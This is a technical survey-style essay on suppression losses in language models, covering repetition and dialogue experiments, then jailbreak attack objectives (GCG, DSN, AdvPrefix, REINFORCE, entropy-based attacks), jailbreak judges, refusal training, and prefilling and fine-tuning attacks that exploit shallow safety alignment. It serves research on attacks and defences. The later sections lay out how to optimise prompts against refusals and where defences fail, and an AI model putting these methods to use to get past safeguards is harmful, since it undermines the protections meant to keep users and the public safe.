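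The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that unlikelihood losses alone don't correct the skewed probabilities that likelihood training produces. It also reports that randomly hiding repeated words from the model during training reduces repetition substantially, and that several earlier remedies may work because they too penalise repetition in the training data. On this account, repetition in the data contributes more to the problem than the likelihood loss does. This explanation fits the token-level results better than the sequence-level ones, since the sequence-level version penalises repetition in the model's own output and was more effective than the token-level version.

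The unlikelihood loss still works on recent models. He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, studied Qwen3 models, which sometimes looped on competition mathematics until they ran out of space. They collected loops from the models' own answers and applied unlikelihood to each repeated passage, given everything written before it. A second loss taught the model when to stop by training it to match a frozen copy that could see the solution. Compared with the same training without these losses, using both raised average accuracy by 4.84 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.73 for the 4-billion model and 1.32 for the 8-billion model. These figures don't separate the effects of the two losses, but the researchers report that each reduced the fault it was meant to fix.

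*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a less successful attempt, which used DPO on a 27-billion-parameter model that repeated itself in 46% of its answers. Reducing repetition further also suppressed the model's reasoning, and a short training run on only 218 pairs of answers made repetition worse.

### What replaces the suppressed words

Dialogue experiments show more directly where the freed probability goes. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used unlikelihood training to reduce copying from the conversation and repetition within a reply. On long answers to questions, penalising repetition cut it from 61.7% to 5.5%, and the answers overlapped more with human ones. But when the researchers penalised only copying in conversations based on Wikipedia, copying fell from 44.1% to 22.9% while repetition rose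 from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both brought copying to 31.3% and repetition to 0.9%.

They also penalised words in proportion to how much the model overused them. The most frequent words made up 40.0% of human chat and 49.1% of the model's. The strongest penalty they tried reduced the model's share to 39.9%.

| Words | Human | Before | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 40.0% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
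| Medium | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| Rare | 20.0% | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| Rarest | 10.0% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

The penalty corrected the share of frequent words but not the whole distribution. The share of medium-frequency words rose above the human level, while that of the rarest words rose by only half a percentage point. The rarest words would have gained about 1.2 points if the other groups had shared the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. A shortfall is expected from the softmax gradient, since suppression raises the logits of likelier words more. The strongest penalty also raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. Weaker penalties raised it less but also changed the distribution less.

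He and Glass found a similar problem with dull replies. A model trained on phone conversations gave the same reply, typically "I don't know", to 37.4% of inputs. They trained the model against any reply that became too common, and the share fell to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in human conversation. Human judges preferred the new model's replies in 36% of comparisons and the old model's in 18%, with the rest tied. But some of the new replies were unrelated to the conversation. When the other speaker was describing long-haired dogs, the old model replied "i do n't know" and the new one "i 've been in a very very good shape".

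Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, identified a general weakness of penalising replies by frequency. Such training misses generic replies that are rare and introduces rare replies that are meaningless.

### Hostile replies that an attacker could trigger

He and Glass also used suppression for something close to modern safety training. They wrote 500 hostile sentences and, for each one, searched for an input that made the model assign the sentence at least as much probability as it typically assigned to a correct human reply. They then trained the model to lower the sentence's probability on that input until it fell below this threshold, and searched again. They tested how far the effect carried over on a second list of 500 similar sentences, which they never trained on. The percentages below are the share of sentences for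 which the search succeeded.

| Conversations | Trained sentences | Unseen sentences | Unseen, with 2,000 paraphrases added to training | Perplexity, before and with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2.0% | 0% | 59.5 → 62.1 |
| Phone calls | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 → 43.5 |
| Film subtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6.0% | 70.8 → 74.1 |

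(The success threshold for phone calls was slightly different, so the rows aren't directly comparable.)

Suppression carried over only partly to new wordings. In the phone-call model, about half of the unseen sentences that had been vulnerable remained so until He and Glass added paraphrases to the training list. The unseen sentences were close variants of the trained ones, and the researchers tested the model with the same search they had used in training, so the experiment is weak evidence about hostile replies of a different kind or about other attacks.

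The side effects came from words that hostile and ordinary sentences share. Frequent words in the hostile list became improbable in normal text too, so the researchers exempted seven very common tokens from the penalty. In the experiment on dull replies, the model began to ramble ungrammatically, probably because every negative example ended with the same end-of-reply token and training had made that token less likely. Cutting the penalty on this token to a tenth solved the problem, but removing the penalty produced extremely short replies. In their 2026 work, He and colleagues exempted such tokens completely, but they had a separate loss to teach the model when to stop.

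### Contradictions, and choosing an alternative

Repetition is easy to detect automatically, but detecting a contradiction requires understanding what the statements mean. Li and colleagues used a dataset that labels pairs of statements as consistent, neutral or contradictory, based on crowdworkers' annotations of what each statement asserts. Ordinary training made contradictions more likely than neutral statements, probably because a contradiction shares many words with the statement it contradicts ("I love running" and "I do not like running"). They used likelihood training on the consistent and neutral statements and unlikelihood training on the contradictions.

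| Measure, on held-out pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral statements | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Neutral statement more probable than the contradiction | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity of ordinary conversation | 11.4 | 11.9 |

In a harder version with full conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model favoured the neutral statement 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. These tests measure the probability of sentences that people wrote, so they don't show what the model generates instead of the contradiction, or whether it contradicts itself in different words.

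Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, did judge the replies that models wrote. Their loss pairs each unwanted token with an alternative, which it draws at random from the model's own top predictions, favouring the more probable ones. If $s^-$ is the logit of the unwanted token and $s^+$ that of the alternative, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

A CRINGE training step lowers the unwanted token's logit $s^-$ and raises the alternative's logit $s^+$ by the same amount, $\sigma(s^- - s^+)$ for a step size of 1, and leaves the other logits unchanged. This amount shrinks toward zero as $s^-$ falls well below $s^+$. CRINGE therefore specifies which token should gain probability, whereas unlikelihood training doesn't.

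However, the model supplies the alternative to be promoted, and that alternative may also be bad. In the earlier example, a harmful answer had a probability of 0.60, a partly harmful one 0.25, a refusal 0.10 and nonsense 0.05. Drawing from the three alternatives in proportion to their probabilities would select the partly harmful answer 62.5% of the time, and one step would then raise its probability to 0.53, whereas unlikelihood raised it only to 0.42. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to offer reasonable candidates.

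They remedy this by repeating the process. After each round of training, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training resumes with the labeled replies added. If a different bad reply has become more likely, it can be used as a negative example in the next round.

"The CRINGE Loss: Learning what language not to model" compares CRINGE with several other methods on replying to toxic messages and avoiding contradictions. FUDGE, PACER and the reranker use a second model to steer the wording or choose among finished replies. DIRECTOR adds a classifier to the language model itself, and in its "shared" version the two parts use the same parameters. The sigmoid method scores each token separately, as word2vec does, so suppressing one token doesn't automatically make the others more likely. The F1 columns measure word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation.

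| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Non-contradictory replies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 15.4 | 88.0% | 16.3 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 15.5 | 91.5% | 17.7 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Sigmoid | 94.7% | 16.5 | 93.8% | 18.9 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| DIRECTOR, shared | 94.4% | 16.2 | 92.5% | 18.4 |
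| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

Unlikelihood training beat every method that used a separate model, but on safety it was about eight points behind CRINGE after one round. This fits the idea that it helps to specify a replacement for the suppressed token, though the sigmoid method did just as well without specifying one. In both CRINGE and the sigmoid method, suppressing a token doesn't directly raise all the others. The 99.9% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the classifier that measured safety also labelled the training replies. A separate test with a different toxicity detector also favoured CRINGE.

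The advantage was smaller in open conversation, where users had marked replies as good or bad. Average F1 was 14.9 for the original model, 17.5 for unlikelihood and 17.8 for both versions of CRINGE. On topics absent from training, unlikelihood scored slightly higher than repeated CRINGE, 18.5 to 17.8.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that trained models similarly combine suppression and promotion. When a question contains "not", some components weaken the original answer while others promote a favoured alternative of the same type. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", for example, they weaken Madrid and promote an answer such as Paris. The suppression was often too weak, and models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, more often when they had been confident of it. A training loss that required a larger shift for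 more confident answers reduced these failures and damaged general ability less than standard fine-tuning did.

Recent evidence also suggests that promoting wanted outputs may not be enough to suppress unwanted ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that training on correct answers to multiple-choice questions barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. During one critical phase of training, negative examples improved accuracy much more per example than positive ones did, and near-misses had the most influence. However, the model only had to choose among prewritten answers, so the study didn't address what a model generates in place of a suppressed output.

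### Suppressing bad text, removing it or labelling it

A developer can also deal with bad text before the model learns to produce it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, using an automatic score for each sentence or line of code. They tried to reduce toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and violations of the Python style guide.

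The unlikelihood models learned good segments in the usual way and learned to assign lower probability to every token in bad ones. Filtering removed low-scoring documents. Conditional training kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, then prompted the model with the "good" marker when it was in use. Two reward-weighted methods, RWR and AWR, gave higher-scoring text more weight.

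| Method | Unwanted text in ordinary use | Under adversarial prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | Large fall for toxicity, slight for the other two | Best for toxicity by a wide margin, worst for personal information | Very low word-prediction accuracy after toxicity training, normal after personal-information training, worst at writing working code |
| Filtering | Best or second best | Among the most robust overall | Largest loss for personal information and code style, but best at writing working code |
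| Conditional training | Best for toxicity and personal information | Among the most robust overall | Close to ordinary training, except at writing working code |
| RWR and AWR | Slight fall | Better than ordinary training | Significant loss |

(The general-ability column combines several tests, including how closely each model's predictions matched those of a much larger model, so a method can do badly on one and well on another.)

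Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Conditional training and filtering did best overall, and neither trains the model to make any text less likely. Every method still had weaknesses, and adversarial prompts kept producing worse output through all ten rounds of testing.

Unlikelihood's mixed results look to me like the same trade-off at two strengths of suppression. It strongly suppressed unwanted text in the toxicity experiment, but the model lost much of its ability to predict ordinary words. The model kept that ability in the personal-information experiment, where the unwanted text hardly decreased. This is only a guess, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each task. These models also had to learn language and avoid bad text at the same time, which is harder than correcting a finished model. Unlikelihood also slightly increased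 repetition here, even though Welleck and colleagues designed it to prevent repetition.

### A different loss with the same name

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reported a much worse failure. They compared DPO with a baseline they called "unlikelihood", which raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. When they used the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, one summary began "girl when when when" and continued with almost nothing but "when". They kept the baseline for a simple task, continuing film reviews with a positive tone, but dropped it from the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output was generally meaningless.

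Their explanation was that nothing limited how far training could lower the rejected answer's probability. That is a fair criticism of the loss they used, which was gradient ascent. Unlikelihood training, as Welleck and colleagues defined it, pushes a token's probability down less strongly as the token becomes less likely, so the "when when when" result is evidence against gradient ascent rather than against their method.

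It also shows that promoting a good answer at the same time doesn't necessarily prevent collapse. Likelihood training gains less as the preferred answer approaches certainty, while gradient ascent has no such limit. He and Glass also combined gradient ascent with ordinary training, and their models stayed fluent once they had protected the common tokens. But they stopped lowering a hostile sentence's probability once it fell below their threshold, which gave their training the limit that the DPO baseline lacked.

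## What attack objectives raise and lower

An attacker who can change only the prompt wants a harmful answer and usually doesn't care how the model words it. If $H$ is the set of all replies that would carry out the request, the ideal loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call this the oracle objective. Nobody can compute it in practice, because $H$ contains the same information in every possible wording. Attackers therefore optimise something simpler and hope that harmful answers come with it. Each substitute has its own loopholes, which are replies that satisfy the objective without carrying out the request.

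| What the attacker optimises | Harmless replies that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Raise the probability of one agreeing opening | Agreement, then a change of subject or a refusal |
| Lower the probability of listed refusal phrases | A refusal in other words |
| Raise a judge's average score | Text that the judge wrongly scores as harmful |
| Make the first token unpredictable | Refusals that begin in many different ways |

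### Raising the probability of an agreeing opening

Later attacks have followed the objective in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023). Its attack, GCG, searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the reply is likely to begin with a sentence agreeing to help. GCG minimizes $-\log p(t \mid x)$, where $t$ is that opening sentence and $x$ is the request with the added text. Developers use the same likelihood loss in training. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a reply that begins by agreeing will often go on to comply.

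Promotion can be very effective at producing an exact text. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) found an input that made a Llama 2 chat model output a chosen string of random digits every time, although the string's probability had been practically zero (*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*). Longer targets generally needed longer inputs, which is one reason to target only the opening of an answer.

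However, the probability of an opening is the total probability of every reply that starts with it, including the harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG against four models with 50 harmful requests and labelled the 800 replies by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused. Gemma 2, a newer model, rarely refused but almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. In one example, a model answered a request about explosives as if it were a question about gardening.

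Prompts with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more replies that were empty or off-topic, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then wrote the agreeing opening into the model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling, which has the same effect as reducing the loss to zero. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before. This is strong evidence that the objective itself is flawed, because it shows that even a perfect search would usually have failed.

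Zhu and colleagues call the objective "misspecified" for this reason, and "overconstrained" because it requires the same wording from every model. When they replaced the first words of the target with ones that Llama 3 uses more often, the search reached a lower loss and more attacks succeeded. They then chose openings for each model that the model was already fairly likely to write and that tended to lead to full answers. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%, though their abstract gives a larger gain, from 14% to 80%. They conclude that safety training against the usual openings generalizes poorly to unfamiliar ones.

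Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*. A high loss generally meant that the attack had failed, but a low loss didn't distinguish successes from failures. They judged success by matching keywords, so a low loss apparently didn't even ensure that the reply contained no refusal phrases.

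One reason may be that the loss weights every token in the target opening equally, which *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies as a problem. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With one prompt, the first token has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99 each. With another, all ten have 0.6. The average loss per token is 0.47 for the first prompt and 0.51 for the second, so the attacker would keep the first. But the model would begin with the target token only 1% of the time, compared with 60% for the second prompt, and a reply that begins differently may well be a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues compared 50 prompts from the end of a GCG search, the one with the lowest loss didn't have the highest success rate.

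Their remedy is to give the early tokens more weight. (The formula in the paper multiplies each token's probability by its weight, which only adds a constant to the loss and can't change which prompt is best. Presumably their code applies the weights to the logarithms instead.)

### Lowering the probability of refusals

Zhou and colleagues also argue that refusals are a better target than harmful answers because they vary less. A refusal usually contains one of a few stock phrases, while a harmful answer can contain almost anything. They therefore add an unlikelihood penalty on a list of refusal phrases to the usual promotion term. In simplified form, the combined loss is

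$$-\log p(t \mid x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{r} \log\bigl(1 - p(r \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $r$ runs over the listed phrases at each position in the reply, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose unlikelihood because a gradient-ascent term could overwhelm the promotion term.

The new attack, DSN, succeeded more often than GCG on every model in the table below. The first pair of columns counts replies without refusal phrases as successes, and the second pair uses HarmBench's judge model to identify successes.

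| Model | No refusal phrase, GCG | No refusal phrase, DSN | HarmBench judge, GCG | HarmBench judge, DSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 38% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 69% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B | 45% | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma2-9B | 68% | 78% | 56% | 71% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of suppression, because DSN differs from GCG in both the refusal penalty and the extra weight on early tokens. Zhou and colleagues' ablation varies only $\alpha$, including a run with $\alpha = 0$, and keeps the promotion term in place. It therefore isolates what suppression adds to promotion, but not what suppression would do alone.

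Geiping and colleagues tried suppression alone, looking for inputs that made a list of possible refusals unlikely. The search achieved this objective, but the Llama 2 models still refused, using mock-Shakespearean English instead. One reply began, "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote". The researchers give a few examples rather than a success rate, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

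Refusals are a narrow class only in that models usually word them similarly. A model can decline in as many wordings as it can comply, so a list of refusal phrases covers only the usual ones. Similarly, a model can still give an answer that unlearning was meant to remove by wording it differently.

The two terms might work better together because each penalises some refusals that the other misses. The promotion term penalises a Shakespearean refusal, which avoids the listed phrases but doesn't begin with the agreeing sentence. The suppression term penalises a reply that begins with that sentence and then refuses in the usual words. Neither term penalises a reply that agrees and then says nothing useful.

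Xie and colleagues combine promotion and suppression in a different way. Let $y^-$ be a harmful target answer, $y^+$ a harmless answer that the model would normally give, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a reference model from before safety training. Leaving out some extra weights and a term that keeps the prompt readable, their attack minimises

$$\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

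DPO widens the same gap during training, with $y^+$ as the preferred answer. The attacker looks for prompts where the gap is small or reversed.

This attack succeeded 48.1% of the time against Vicuna-13B, compared with 29.4% for GCG, with one try per request on requests not used in training. Against Llama 2, it succeeded 4.8% of the time and GCG 1.0%. The two attacks also search differently, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. Xie and colleagues tested the gap separately on models deliberately trained with a hidden trigger phrase. The gap was reversed for nearly 99% of prompts with the trigger and about 20% of prompts without it. But this test was close to circular, because the trigger had produced the harmful answers used in the comparison.

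The $y^+$ term is described as an unlikelihood term, but it is a plain log-probability and has no lower limit. If the probability of the harmless answer falls from 10% to 0.01% while that of the harmful one stays at one in a million, the loss falls by about 6.9, ignoring the reference model. The lost probability could have gone to a different refusal.

### When a missing refusal counts as success

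Phrase matching is a poor way to evaluate attacks that suppress refusals, because it measures exactly what they optimise. It could have counted all the Shakespearean refusals that Geiping and colleagues reported as successful attacks.

Zhou and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and used the labels to test several judges. Phrase matching was right 74% of the time. GPT-4 and the HarmBench judge were each right 80% of the time. A majority vote of those two and a model that detects contradictions was right 82% of the time. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, did worse than phrase matching, at 60%.

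Phrase matching can wrongly count an attack as a success or a failure. It counts a success if the model repeats the agreeing sentence but never answers, or if it refuses after the point where the check stops. It counts a failure if the model gives harmful instructions and then adds that they are illegal. Disclaimers like this may explain why GCG's success rate on Llama-2-13B was only 24% by phrase matching but 53% by the HarmBench judge.

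Suppression directly increases one of these kinds of error, by favouring replies that avoid the listed phrases without complying. This can bias comparisons between attacks, whereas errors unrelated to the objective would affect all attacks about equally. It is therefore reassuring that DSN also did better than GCG on the HarmBench judge, which wasn't part of DSN's objective.

Different methods of judging whether an attack succeeded can give very different results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Averaged over three models, its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, 63% by a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% by a language model using the criteria of StrongREJECT, a stricter evaluation method. The phrase-matching rate is probably so high because a refusal in another language contains no English refusal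 phrase. For another attack, DeepInception, the classifier was stricter than the language model, reporting no successes while the language model reported 37.3%. Without human labels, these figures can't establish which judge was right.

Judge models also tend to count empty agreement as harm. GCG succeeded on Gemma 2 about 10% of the time according to Zhu and colleagues' hand labels, but nearly 40% of the time according to the highest estimate from existing judges. The judges' errors came from incomplete and off-topic replies, which are common in newer models, and they never counted an outright refusal as a success. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers worked mainly with older models, which usually either refused or complied.

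Researchers still use phrase matching because it is fast and free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the primary measure for about 215,000 replies but also reports results from a language-model judge. Reporting both is a reasonable compromise because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the scoring method.

### Scoring the meaning of answers

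Some newer attacks make a judge's opinion of the answer part of the objective. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, look for a prompt that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(y)\big]$$

the average score $h$ that a judge gives to the model's replies. If $h(y)$ is an accurate probability that $y$ is harmful, this average is the probability of a harmful reply, which is what the oracle objective measures.

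The attack estimates its objective from a few replies at a time. It raises the probability of replies that the judge scores above the average of the others and lowers the probability of those scored below it. HarmBench's safety training also promotes some outputs and suppresses others, but here most of the examples come from the model under attack and change as the search proceeds. If the model switches to refusing in Shakespearean English, the judge should score those refusals low too, and the attack will then make them less likely.

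The table compares this objective with the usual agreeing opening on 200 HarmBench requests, using GCG's search for both.

| Model | Agreeing opening | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

(Circuit breakers are a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own harmful answers. The abstract's figure of 50% against this defence covers only requests on which an attack had already worked against the undefended model.)

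The same judge guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, so the attack may have partly exploited the judge's mistakes. A second set of experiments used another search method, guided by a different HarmBench judge. The new objective still did better on all five undefended models, but the gains were smaller on some. The success rate rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. Either the new judge or the new search method could explain the smaller gains.

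Geisler and colleagues also added the sampled replies one kind at a time on Llama 3 8B. Adding a random reply to the fixed opening raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%. Such a reply is usually harmless at first, so adding it mainly pushes the model away from what it already says. Success rose to 56% once the objective also included a harmful reply that the model had produced during the search, and to 73% with the model's most likely reply added. These results fit the idea that pushing away from refusals helps little until there is a realistic harmful answer to promote, though they come from an ablation on a single model.

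The attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) targets a range of replies with the same meaning instead of a fixed opening. Its average success rate was 99.71% on 26 open models.

Circuit breakers looked almost unbreakable under attacks with the usual objective, but changing only the objective raised the attack success rate more than tenfold. Geisler and colleagues also expect developers to concentrate on blocking the usual agreeing opening because it is so widely used. A low success rate in tests with the usual objective may therefore show only that a model has learned to avoid or recover from one kind of opening.

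### What the search changes

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies at each stage of several attacks and used StrongREJECT to score their harmfulness from 0 to 1. The scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5.

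During a GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals became less common, but the replies that weren't refusals became no more likely to be seriously harmful. So although GCG's loss contains only a promotion term, its main effect was to suppress refusals. Beyer and colleagues first thought this was because GCG's target, an agreeing opening, rewards only compliance. But Geisler and colleagues' objective, which rewards harmful content, gave very similar results, and Beyer and colleagues say the reason is unclear. One possible explanation is that Geisler and colleagues' attack normally uses the HarmBench judge, which Zhu and colleagues found too generous to incomplete and off-topic answers. If such answers already score well, more harmful ones would not score much higher.

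Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective that specifies neither a wanted nor an unwanted output. Like the maximum-entropy loss in the unlearning experiment, it spreads probability as evenly as possible, but only for the first token of the reply. A safety-trained model normally begins its reply to a harmful request in one of a few ways, most of which lead to a refusal. Spreading the probability makes other beginnings more likely, and some of those lead to compliance.

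This makes the objective look weak when the evaluator checks one reply and strong when the evaluator checks fifty and requires only one success. The table shows both measures at the end of the search.

| Model | Agreeing opening, 1 reply | Entropy, 1 reply | Agreeing opening, best of 50 | Entropy, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
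| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B when the usual attack is tested with one reply per request, but less safe when it is tested with fifty. One reply is a fair test of what a single user is likely to see, while many replies better indicate what a persistent attacker or a very large number of users will eventually find. Even without any attack text, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply among fifty for 46% of requests.

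The last row shows a model trained to recover from a partly agreeing answer and refuse. It looks almost secure with one reply per request, but with fifty, both attacks succeeded on more than half of the requests. Beyer and colleagues suspect that its training covered only a particular kind of agreeing answer, while the entropy objective produces a wider variety.

Taking the best of fifty replies also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of fifty harmless replies about 39% of the time. Tests that sample many replies therefore need a judge with very few false positives, and StrongREJECT was designed with that aim.

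### Failed attacks and new targets

A prompt that works on one request often works on others. Zhou and colleagues found that a given prompt had a similar success rate across different sets of harmful requests. Prompts transferred much less reliably to other models. Those found using Llama or Vicuna succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo in roughly 50% to 60% of cases on average, but neither Zhou and colleagues' attack nor GCG transferred to the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini models tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

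These attacks leave the weights fixed, so none of them can make the model collapse. A failed attack produces only a refusal, an off-topic answer or an odd style. An attacker can therefore use an objective with no lower limit, such as Xie and colleagues'.

An attack can still make an individual reply incoherent. When Geiping and colleagues promoted a repeated greeting to make replies extremely long, the model soon stopped following the target text and produced gibberish. Beyer and colleagues sometimes got incoherent replies when they maximised entropy over more than the first token.

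When the attacker alters the model itself, its output can again collapse into incoherent text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that removing an internal feature associated with refusal raised the attack success rate on one model to 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a control that removed a random feature. The researchers also checked whether the replies were coherent, since a damaged model might stop refusing only because it could no longer write sensibly. Depending on the pair of models, 77% to 100% of the replies passed, so broken text does not explain most of the successes.

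## Training a model to give refusals and other wanted answers

Refusal training is the standard way to make a model decline harmful requests. Developers pair each harmful request with a refusal and train the model to reproduce the refusal token by token. For a request $x$ and a refusal with tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

They also train on harmless requests with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals could lower this loss by refusing everything. The loss contains no harmful answers, so their probability falls only because the probability of the refusal rises.

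### What the model learns

Most of the learning happens in the first few words of a refusal. Suppose the untrained model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.01 and each later token, given the tokens before it, a probability of 0.9. The first token then has a loss of 4.6 and each later token 0.1. A training step raises the first token's logit by 0.99 and each later token's by 0.1.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B before any safety training, and it replied harmfully to 68.6%. When they started its reply with one of five short refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on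 declining, so safety training could get most of its effect by promoting a refusal opening. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Such uniform openings may also explain why removing a single internal feature can disable refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works out the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the model's last internal state:

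$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token $k$, and $r$ is the refusal's first token. Training moves the state in the direction of $-g$, which is toward $w_r$. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the states for requests about weapons, fraud and drugs in roughly the same direction, and an attacker who removes that direction removes most of the refusals. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, refusals with more varied openings spread the changes over more directions and made this attack less effective. This evidence comes from one small model, but varying the openings takes little effort.

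The model also has to learn when to refuse. The loss doesn't specify what to do with a harmful request that the model fails to recognise as harmful, and in practice the model answers it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's refusal-trained o3. Two prompts asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one worded as a request for instructions.

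### How far into an answer the training reaches

Qi and colleagues measured the depth of safety training directly. They took harmful answers to their 330 requests, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed them token by token to a safety-trained model and to its untrained counterpart. At each position they computed the *KL divergence* between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

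This is zero where the models agree and grows as they differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama 2 and Gemma. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model predicted its continuation much as the untrained one did. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

The probability of a whole answer can hide the problem. If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer has zero probability, even if the model would write the rest with certainty after that token. The usual training doesn't correct this. Example refusals written by people don't start by helping and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would need correcting.

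Prefilling and fine-tuning both exploit this weakness. The safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given forty. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The largest changes were again in the first tokens.

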